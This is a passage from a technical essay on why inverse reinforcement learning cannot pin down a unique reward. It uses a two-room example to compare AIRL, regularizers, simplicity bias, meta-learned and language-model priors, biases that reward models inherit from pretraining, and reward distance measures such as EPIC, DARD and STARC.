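The h terms can absorb any shaping, while g takes only the state as input. g provably recovers the true reward, and h the value function, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes and the states are suitably linked.

Suppose two rewards that depend only on the state both fit the behavior. They differ by a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that cannot depend on the action, so every action available in s must lead to a state with the same Φ. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, Φ is constant everywhere, and so is the difference between the rewards. The two rooms satisfy this condition because the agent can reach both from room 1.

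A robot that must move to an adjacent square of a checkerboard on every step does not satisfy the condition. Every move takes it to a square of the other color, so no chain links the two colors. An extra reward for every black square wouldn't change the robot's behavior, because it spends every second step on black regardless. If an engineer later allows the robot to stand still, that extra reward can change what it does. Fu and colleagues suggest adding an option to stay put in each state as one way to satisfy the condition.

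The condition isn't enough to identify the reward when outcomes are random, although Fu and colleagues state a more general theorem about state-only rewards that doesn't require deterministic outcomes. If both buttons break and every press sends the agent to a random room, the rooms are still linked, but the demonstrator's behavior cannot show which room it prefers.

The table shows what each method should return in the two rooms with the original wiring, assuming that the demonstrator has the room reward and sometimes slips, and that training succeeds with ample data.

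| Method | Reward, up to scale and a constant | Agent after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy deep IRL on states | Room reward | Goes to room 2 |
| Guided cost learning with weak penalties | Room reward | Goes to room 2 |
| Generative adversarial imitation, perfect match | Constant | Has no preference |
| AIRL, unrestricted f | Imitation reward | Ends up in room 1 |
| AIRL, split, g sees room and button | Any equivalent reward | Depends on training |
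| AIRL, split, g sees only the room | Room reward | Goes to room 2 |

When g's input includes the button, the data determine only the sum of the reward and shaping terms, so g can be any member of the class and h will compensate. In their continuous-control experiments, Fu and colleagues made g linear and used a network only for h, which made the shaping term much more flexible than the reward.

### Regularizing the policy or the reward

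Using a policy regularizer Ω means assuming that the demonstrator maximizes return minus Ω, so Ω is part of the behavior model. In the maximum causal entropy model, Ω is the negative Shannon entropy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) extends AIRL to other strongly convex regularizers. With a strongly convex regularizer, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, so a constant reward no longer explains all behavior.

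Changing the regularizer Ω changes which reward functions fit the same behavior. Suppose the demonstrator presses the better button 92 percent of the time and rewards depend only on the room. Under Shannon entropy with weight 0.2, this implies that the reward in room 2 is 1 higher than in room 1. Under one version of Tsallis entropy, which penalizes the sum of squared probabilities, the same behavior and weight imply a difference of only about 0.34. In both cases, shaping the reward still leaves the behavior unchanged, as Jeon and colleagues prove for any such regularizer.

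Their method also chooses a particular member of the class, given by

t(s, a) = Ω′(s, a) − E[Ω′(s, a′)] + Ω(π_E(·|s))

where Ω′(s, a) is the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a, and the average is over the demonstrator's actions. For Shannon entropy, t is log π_E. An agent that plans with t under the same regularizer minimizes the total divergence between its own action probabilities and the demonstrator's, so it copies the demonstrator even after the rewiring.

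Penalizing the reward doesn't change which reward functions fit the behavior equally well. A weak penalty only affects which of them is learned, while a strong one can also lead to a reward outside that set, which fits the behavior less well. *RIZE* (2025) describes one example, IQ-Learn, which learns action values, computes rewards from them, and penalizes the squares of those rewards. *LS-IQ* (2023) shows that one such penalty amounts to setting fixed reward targets, for instance 1 for the demonstrator's steps and −1 for the learner's.

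A Lipschitz penalty limits how much the reward can change per unit of distance between inputs. A gradient penalty is softer and discourages steep slopes at sampled inputs. In the two-room example, the choice of reward depends on how the engineer represents rooms and buttons as numbers. If the two rooms are as far apart as the two buttons, the equivalent reward with the smallest maximum slope is the imitation reward, up to a constant. The equivalent reward with the smallest maximum slope sends the agent to room 2 only if the rooms are more than three times as far apart as the buttons.

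### Whether networks favor simple rewards

Supporters of deep IRL can also appeal to a bias toward simplicity that is built into neural networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many weight settings produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more such settings than complex ones, so random weights usually produce a simple function.

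*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests whether training preserves this preference. It measures how often stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds each function that fits the data. It then compares this with how probable the function is among random networks that fit the same data. The two probabilities correlate closely, which suggests that the preference comes mainly from the architecture rather than the training method. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) develops the same argument.

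Not all networks prefer simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that researchers have designed activation functions that make networks favor complex functions, and that transformers can favor simplicity so strongly that they fail to learn some patterns from noisy data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a bias towards simplicity makes a good guess likely when the target function is simple.

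In the two-room example, whether a simplicity bias favors the room reward depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the network receives the room and the button as two binary inputs, the room reward depends on one input, while the imitation reward depends on whether the two are equal. A network with a simplicity bias should therefore prefer the room reward. But robots often receive commands as destinations. If the engineer labels the buttons by where they originally led, the imitation reward becomes −0.5 for "go to room 1" and 0 for "go to room 2". It then also depends on only one input, so the room reward is no longer simpler.

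*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression. In this account, a network switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the improvement in predicting the data outweighs the extra complexity. Equivalent rewards predict the demonstrator's behavior equally well, so more demonstrations never cause a switch between them.

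In some deep IRL methods, the network and its regularizers have little influence on which reward is learned. If the demonstrator presses each button at least some of the time, unrestricted AIRL has only one solution, log π_E, even when a simpler equivalent reward exists. The network and its regularizers can matter when the network takes both state and action as input and the method leaves the shaping undetermined, as in the split version of AIRL where g takes the button as an input.

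The experiments on ordinary networks also used fixed training data, and the networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* reached zero training error. In adversarial IRL, half the training data come from a policy that keeps changing, and zero error is impossible by the end of training because the learner's steps look like the demonstrator's. Fu and colleagues write that a reward can "forget" the signal it gave an earlier policy, making it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. They reduce this problem by including samples from the previous 20 rounds of training.

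*SimBa* (2024) offers some related evidence from reinforcement learning. It introduces an architecture with a stronger simplicity bias than the standard one and finds that performance on humanoid control tasks keeps improving as the network grows. But its networks learn policies and values for a known reward. A value function has to reflect the effects of actions, which a reward should leave out if it is to stay valid when those effects change.

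## Learning the prior from other tasks or from pretrained models

Demonstrations of other tasks and the text that language models learn from contain evidence about what people want, which an untrained network's preference for simple functions does not reflect. Supporters of learned priors argue that an engineer can use this evidence to estimate a prior instead of guessing one. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to the example of people, who can infer a stranger's goal from one or two demonstrations because they have spent years learning how others go about similar tasks.

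### Sharing a prior across tasks

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat each task's reward as a draw from a distribution that nobody knows. The observer starts with a prior over that distribution, called a hyperprior, and updates it with every demonstration. If η stands for the unknown distribution and D₁ to Dₙ for the demonstrations so far, the prior for the next task's reward R is

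p(R | D₁, …, Dₙ) = ∫ p(R | η) p(η | D₁, …, Dₙ) dη

Suppose an observer has watched ten people in the two rooms, both before and after the electrician swapped the wires, and knows that everyone has either the room reward or the imitation reward. After the change, eight people still went to room 2 and two still followed their routine. With a uniform hyperprior over the share of people who have the room reward, the observer estimates that the eleventh person has it with probability (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75 percent. An agent that plans with the average reward then goes to room 2 after the rewiring.

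If the observer had seen those ten people only under the original wiring, the estimate would still be 50 percent, and the agent would be indifferent between going to room 2 and staying in room 1. Observing more people under that wiring wouldn't change this. Extra tasks reduce the ambiguity only if some of them distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behavior in the original environment.

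Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their hierarchical method on random decision problems with 20 tasks and demonstrations of 50 steps. It lost less return than a version that assumed one reward for all demonstrations, and its advantage grew with more demonstrations. The single-reward version slowly got worse because it had to fit one reward to a growing number of different goals. But they generated the rewards from a hierarchical model like the one their method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when tasks have less in common.

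They also propose replacing the noise level β with a prior on how much return the demonstrator's policy loses, which they find easier to justify than a formula for the demonstrator's mistakes. The algorithm samples policies that could have produced the demonstrations, computes each policy's loss under each candidate reward, and gives more weight to rewards under which the losses are plausible under the prior.

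### Learning where training should start

A neural network can store the lessons of earlier tasks in its starting weights. Xu and colleagues split each earlier task's demonstrations into a training set and a test set. From starting weights θ, the algorithm takes one step of size α towards a better fit on the training set:

φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

Here L is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. The algorithm then adjusts θ so that the updated weights φ fit the test set well, on average over all the tasks. This favors starting weights that can fit a task after a few steps, even if they don't fit any task at the start. For a new task, the engineer starts from θ and takes up to about 20 steps.

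Stopping early acts as a prior because it keeps the reward near the starting point. Suppose the loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature h. Each gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the remaining distance to the best fit by 1 − αh. If αh is 0.1, about 12 percent of the distance remains after 20 steps. A Gaussian prior with precision λ, centered on the starting point, would leave a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the distance, so some λ gives exactly the same answer. Xu and colleagues caution that this correspondence is only rough for deep networks.

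When each pair of room and button has its own reward parameter, training never moves the reward in a shaping direction, so any shaping component learned from earlier tasks remains. Suppose the earlier tasks produce a starting reward of c for both buttons in room 2 and 0 for both in room 1. Training on the two-room demonstrator then ends at a reward with v(2) − v(1) = 0.2 + 0.8c. After the rewiring, the agent leaves room 1 if c exceeds 0.375, but stays there if training starts from zero.

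The same mechanism can mislead an agent when the new task differs from the old ones. If the earlier demonstrators all liked room 1, the starting reward might be 1 for both buttons there and 0 for both in room 2. Training on a demonstrator who likes room 2 then changes these rewards to 0.4 for "stay" and 1.2 for "switch" in room 1, and to 0.6 for "stay" and −0.2 for "switch" in room 2. This reward predicts her behavior as well as the room reward does, so the engineer would see no sign of a problem in the original rooms. After the rewiring, the agent stays in room 1 and presses "switch" for a reward of 1.2 on every step.

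### What the experiments tested

In one set of tests by Xu and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal object on a map, avoid two other objects and prefer some kinds of terrain. The objects came from a collection of 100 images. The agent learned from demonstrations on one map, then had to act on another with the objects rearranged. With fewer than ten demonstrations, starting weights learned from earlier tasks did much better than random ones, even with images that those tasks had not included. With 20 or more, random starting weights did about as well.

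Their harder tests used simulated houses, where the agent had to either go to an object or room, or pick up an object and take it somewhere. There were 1,004 earlier tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Known houses, go to | Known houses, pick up | New houses, go to | New houses, pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 8.2 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 3.7 |
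| Deep IRL, random start | 87.9 | 42.4 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| Deep IRL, start fitted to the average of earlier tasks | 83.7 | 37.3 | 89.7 | 38.3 |
| Deep IRL, learned starting point | 90.7 | 52.3 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Learned starting point, no training on the new task | 35.3 | 6.0 | 34.6 | 4.3 |

The learned starting point helped most with the pick-up tasks. Ordinary pretraining on the same earlier tasks did worse than no pretraining, so data from related tasks can hurt if the algorithm uses it badly. The new houses made little difference, but the tasks in them were the same two kinds as before.

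*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a learned prior helps when the effects of actions or the obstacles change. Its reward f(s, a, m) takes an extra input m, a short code for the task. One network infers m from a single demonstration, and another computes the reward. The learned reward could ignore m and be the same for all tasks, so the method adds a training term that favors rewards whose resulting behavior makes m easy to recover. The training demonstrations don't need task labels.

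After inferring a reward from one demonstration of a new task, they changed the environment and trained a fresh agent on that reward. In a maze, they moved a barrier from the left to the right. In a walking task, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The table gives returns under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Method | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
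|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |
| Reward with an inferred task code | −9.0 | 153 |
| AIRL, one reward for all tasks | −29.1 | −76 |
| Policy copied from one demonstration | −28.6 | −28 |

The inferred reward recovered most of the expert's performance in the maze and nearly half in the walking task, while copying failed in both. This is good evidence that a reward learned across tasks can still work after such changes. It is weaker evidence about AIRL, because a single reward for many goals averages them, and AIRL might have done better with one task at a time. The tasks were also very similar, since the mazes differed only in where the goal was and the ant walked either forwards or backwards.

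Both methods assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. A robot that has learned its prior only from people fetching objects may assign little probability to the goal of patrolling a house along a fixed route.

### Asking a language model what matters

A language model covers a much wider range of tasks than any collection of demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which parts of a situation a reward should ignore. In its task, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the situation, including the positions of the arm and the objects. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and returns a mask m with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for the rest.

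The reward network r takes the state s and the instruction ℓ as inputs. Training adds the following penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual maximum entropy loss:

L_mask = average of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to its jth number. If the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, the penalty pushes the network towards a reward that doesn't change when the person moves. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but the network could then never recover information that the mask removed by mistake.

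The same idea would settle the two-room example if the engineer included the button among the inputs. Suppose the instruction is "I want to be in room 2" and the language model marks the button as irrelevant. Among the equivalent rewards, only those with v(2) − v(1) = 1 have zero penalty, and they equal the room reward up to a constant. A mask that marked the room as irrelevant would conflict with the data, because the demonstrator presses different buttons in the two rooms. But if the inputs included "departs from the routine", a mask that kept only this input would select the imitation reward without conflicting with the data.

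An instruction is also new evidence from the demonstrator, so part of this method's success comes from better data rather than a better prior. The language model's general knowledge matters more when the instruction is incomplete. For an instruction like "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it which instruction would explain the difference. If the person's path bends around the table, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table".

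The experiments simulated people with 242 different preferences over five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. The measure of success was how often the learned reward scored the better of two paths higher. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the masked version. Setting inputs to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks.

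When the instructions were clear, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant number, but about 21 percent of the numbers they marked as relevant were not. With incomplete instructions, that share rose to 47 percent, and completing the instructions first brought it down to about 30 percent. The completed instructions were correct 76 percent of the time over five rounds. Hwang and colleagues used the most accurate of the five rounds for the reward-learning test, so the reported gain from completing instructions may be somewhat overstated.

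Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. When the robot chose among recorded paths, the masked reward's average regret was 45 percent lower than the unmasked network's, or 59 percent lower with perfect masks. These tests changed the objects' positions and the preferences, but not the effects of the robot's actions.

### Letting a language model write the reward

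Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a short Python program, which engineers can read and test. The method searches for a good program in a way loosely modeled on evolution:

1. The language model looks at states from expert demonstrations and writes a set of candidate reward programs.
2. The algorithm scores each program by how well it separates expert states from other states, using the same loss as AIRL.
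3. It picks programs at random, with better ones more likely, and shows the language model their code together with states they scored badly. The model writes a revised version of each.
4. The best programs survive, and the process repeats.

If needed, the algorithm also trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behavior to the examples that should score low. This exposes programs that give high rewards to something the expert would never do.

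Sapora and colleagues first tested the method on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks such as finding a red ball or opening a door. They gave the language model no description of the environment and wrote three new tasks that it could not have seen in training. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the method produced programs that separated successes from failures perfectly. Agents trained on a single program for many tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for agents trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation, with 2,000 demonstrations per task, succeeded 31 percent of the time.

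The new tasks were harder. In one of them, opening a matching door, agents trained on the program succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the true reward. A program that perfectly sorts the recorded examples can thus still be a poor reward to train on. In another new task, even agents trained on the true reward succeeded only 9 percent of the time, so that task is a weak test of the program.

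The table gives average returns for walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The two versions of GRACE used different language models, and the two competing methods each used 200 demonstrations.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | Adversarial imitation | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
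| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE matches or outperforms the other methods on all tasks, but it did clearly worse on Humanoid. They suggest this is because language models are bad at processing the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body.

They also used recordings of people setting timers and using the stopwatch on Android phones. The resulting reward programs correctly separated these from recordings that should score low, but the low-scoring recordings came from other apps, such as the calculator, which made the separation easier. Agents trained on such programs practiced three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator. The language model could also discard screens it considered unnecessary, so its assumptions about the task affected both the examples the reward program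 had to fit and the program it wrote.

Sapora and colleagues take the small number of demonstrations as a sign that language models provide a powerful inductive bias. This is plausible, but they didn't compare their method with a program search that doesn't use a language model, so some of the benefit may come from using short programs instead of neural networks. They also didn't test the programs after changing what actions do.

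A vision-language model can rate the robot's camera images directly, without a program. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a robotics paper on learning rewards from a few demonstrations, describes such models as a source of broad prior knowledge about what images mean. But their scores don't change smoothly from one moment to the next, so they are more useful for coarse judgments than for rewarding every step.

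### Values that reward models inherit from pretraining

A pretrained model may also bring preferences that nobody chose. Developers train chatbots with the help of reward models. They make a reward model by further training a language model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, until it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the final scores still depend on the language model the developer started from.

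They compared ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four based on Google's Gemma. Some of their analyses score every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary as an answer to a question, which finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model trained by the same developer on the same comparisons scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

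They measured the difference more widely with 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever, and psychologists' lists of agency and communion words. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were of medium size. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

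The results for the moral-value word lists were less consistent. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher when the question was about the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the source in the language models. They compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to the agency and communion nouns, and found the same pattern, which was already present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions.

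They also turned the difference between the two language models into a reward. Fine-tuning a language model on a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the original, multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. Very unlikely tokens can produce huge ratios, so they weight the difference by how likely the token is:

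score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Out of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

Next, they trained their own reward models from the two small language models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different source. More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

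That figure doesn't hold for other models. The gap between Llama and a third model, Qwen, persisted even with the largest amount of data. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

### What this implies for inverse reinforcement learning

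These experiments studied reward models trained on comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics of such training, also treats learning from demonstrations of good answers as an IRL problem, but Christian and colleagues did not infer a reward from demonstrations. They also did not test a reward in an environment where actions have new effects, or show whether Llama's or Gemma's preferences are closer to what people want.

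They do show that the starting model can influence a reward even after extensive training on human preferences, and there is reason to expect the same in IRL. More comparisons could narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma because comparisons provide evidence about which answers people prefer. But more behavior from the two-room demonstrator would not remove a bias towards the room reward or the imitation reward, so a reward network started from a pretrained model could keep that model's bias through any amount of training. How strong such biases are in practice is an open question.

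In Masked IRL and GRACE, a language model writes masks or programs, but neither method trains the reward starting from that model, so any bias from it would have to enter through what it writes. An engineer can read a mask or a program and reject it, but she would have to notice the problem first, and a program that rewards the wrong thing may look as sensible as a correct one.

An L1 penalty in the two rooms can favor the imitation reward just because of how the engineer measured the features. A language model can use the instruction and general knowledge about why people move between rooms, which is a good argument for pretrained priors over simple penalties. Masked IRL's results suggest that the model's knowledge helps even when the masks contain mistakes.

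Supporters of penalties can reply that an engineer can calculate in advance which reward a penalty will choose and see exactly what to change if she disagrees. She can't do this with a language model's weights, which makes a pretrained prior much harder to audit. The developer who trained reward models from both Llama and Gemma could have read every comparison in the training data without learning that one model would favor "Freedom" and the other "Love".

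## Fixing one representative by convention

A researcher who distrusts every way of guessing the true reward can pick a member of the equivalence class by a fixed rule, without claiming that it is the demonstrator's reward. Mapmakers similarly measure heights from sea level. Another zero would give the same difference in height between two towns, but maps are easier to compare if they share one. On this view, the choice within a class is a convention that helps people compare rewards, search among them and read them.

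### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models often name one action in each state, the anchor, and set its reward to zero. In a model of shoppers, the anchor might be buying nothing. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a three-step proof that this leaves exactly one reward, provided the observer knows the maximum causal entropy demonstrator's policy, the transition rule and the discount:

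1. The ratio of two actions' probabilities in a state gives the difference between their values.
2. Because the anchor's reward is zero, the value of each state satisfies V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − λ log π(anchor|s), where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. This equation has only one bounded solution.
3. The reward for any action is its value minus γE[V(s′)], where s′ now follows that action.

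Suppose the anchor is "stay" in both rooms and the demonstrator rarely slips. The term −λ log π is then about 0.5 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, so V(1) = 0.5V(1) + 0.5 = 1 and V(2) = 0.5V(2) = 0. Step 3 gives "switch" a reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalize the rule to

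Σ ν(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s), with the sum over actions,

where ν is any fixed reference policy and g is any known function of the state. An anchor is the case where ν always picks the same action. The table shows the results for four choices of ν, all with g = 0.

| What equals zero in each room | Room 1, "stay" | Room 1, "switch" | Room 2, "stay" | Room 2, "switch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for "stay" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
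| The reward for "switch" | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The average over both buttons | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| The average over the demonstrator's choices | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The last row is the imitation reward. Kang calls the anchor rule "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This holds for behavior in a fixed environment. But van der Laan and colleagues caution that equivalent rewards give the same difference in value between two policies only under the demonstrator's own transition rule and discount. An analyst can therefore use any row of the table to predict what happens when someone removes a button, but not when someone rewires one, because rewiring changes the transition rule.

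After the rewiring, all four rewards lead the agent to room 1, and so would any other choice of ν with g = 0. Setting a weighted average to zero in each room removes any extra reward for being in room 2, and the room reward consists of that extra reward.

The rule can also draw on data about rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues note that if a second dataset records the rewards people received for actions drawn from ν, the average reward in each state can serve as g. In the two rooms, the analyst could ask the demonstrator what pressing "stay" is worth to her in each room. Answers of 0 and 1 would give the room reward, and answers of −0.5 and 0 would give the imitation reward.

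### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent with the true reward. This is slow, and a bad reward can pass. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

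Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give this example and propose a distance called EPIC that needs no training. It first puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. The averages contain the same potentials as the reward, with opposite signs, so any shaping cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

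With uniform random draws, the canonical form of the room reward is 1/4 for any step that ends in room 2 and −1/4 for any step that ends in room 1. An agent with this reward would still go to room 2 after the rewiring, because the form keeps the next room as an input. The canonical form of the imitation reward is the imitation reward plus 1/4. The distance between the two rewards depends entirely on the coverage distribution:

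| Steps in the sample | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| The four possible under the old wiring | 0 |
| All eight combinations of room, button and next room | 0.71 |
| The four possible under the new wiring | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimizing one reward instead of the other costs at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the reward that measures the loss, and K limits how much more often the two optimal policies take any step than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound holds for any transition rule, but a sample from the old wiring contains none of the steps that occur after the rewiring, so no K is large enough. A uniform sample of all eight combinations allows K = 8, but then the bound exceeds 100, when no policy in the rooms can lose more than 1.

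A test of EPIC in a simulated maze shows the same dependence. It compared the true reward with one that matched it except for higher values near a spot far from the goal. The EPIC distance between the two was 0.00005 when computed on steps from an expert, who never went to that spot, and 0.40 when random steps were mixed in. An agent trained on the flawed reward had a return of about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward.

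Outside benchmarks, researchers rarely have a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering the rewards that different methods learn, because a result several methods reach is more likely to be correct. But methods can also agree because they share a bias, such as taking the room but not the button as input.

### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC deliberately evaluates rewards on impossible steps because those steps might become possible in a new environment. But a learned reward has no training data for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Suppose a network has learned the room reward perfectly for every possible step but returns 10 for the impossible step "room 1, switch, room 1". EPIC puts the learned reward 0.80 away from the room reward, even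 if the coverage distribution contains only possible steps.

Their alternative, DARD, takes the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ follows s and S″ follows s′. The last term still pairs two states that may not follow each other, because the potentials cancel only if all the terms share the same draws. In a large environment such steps are usually close to possible ones. In the two rooms they aren't: to score "room 2, stay, room 2", DARD still looks up "room 1, switch, room 1", so the faulty 10 affects the result.

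Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, computed on steps produced by random actions.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Network trained on reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
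| Network trained on comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranked the two networks in the wrong order and DARD ranked them in the right one. But the size of a DARD distance doesn't show how much a difference matters. In a second environment, where an agent dodged bouncing balls, an agent trained on a network with a DARD distance of 0.110 did slightly better than an agent trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighboring steps all have similar rewards, and they recommend it only where the effects of actions are unlikely to change.

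Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address datasets that contain only a small fraction of the conceivable steps, where a step is a combination of state, action and next state. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 such combinations, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400. The averages in EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most of their terms are missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical form to make it less dependent on which steps the sample contains. They report that, in settings from gridworlds to StarCraft II, their distance was better at telling whether rewards came from the same agent or different ones. That is useful for recognizing agents, but it doesn't test whether rewards at a small distance lead to the same behavior in a changed environment.

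### A distance for one environment

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances relative to a single environment. They require a canonical form c to meet three conditions:

- c is linear.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same.
- c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only in these ways.

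EPIC and DARD do not qualify, because their canonical forms remove shaping but keep differences that have no effect on expected rewards. STARC divides each canonical reward by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and then measures the distance between the results. The simplest canonical form uses the values of any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

where S′ follows s and a. The faulty 10 has no effect on this form, since the step never occurs. The average of c(R) over π's actions is zero in every state, so the formula gives the same reward as van der Laan and colleagues' rule with ν = π and g = 0.

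The main advantage of STARC is that it bounds regret from above and below. If the learned reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, the distance limits how much worse B can be under the true reward. A large distance also guarantees that some such pair has a large loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

A lower bound of this kind can't hold across all environments, as Gleave and colleagues point out. If every action leads to a random state and rewards depend only on states, all policies do equally well, so even a badly wrong reward doesn't hurt performance. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. The method also uses a policy's values. Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little computation, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing values in a large environment can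 take about as much work as training an agent, which these distances are meant to avoid.

### Searching and reading

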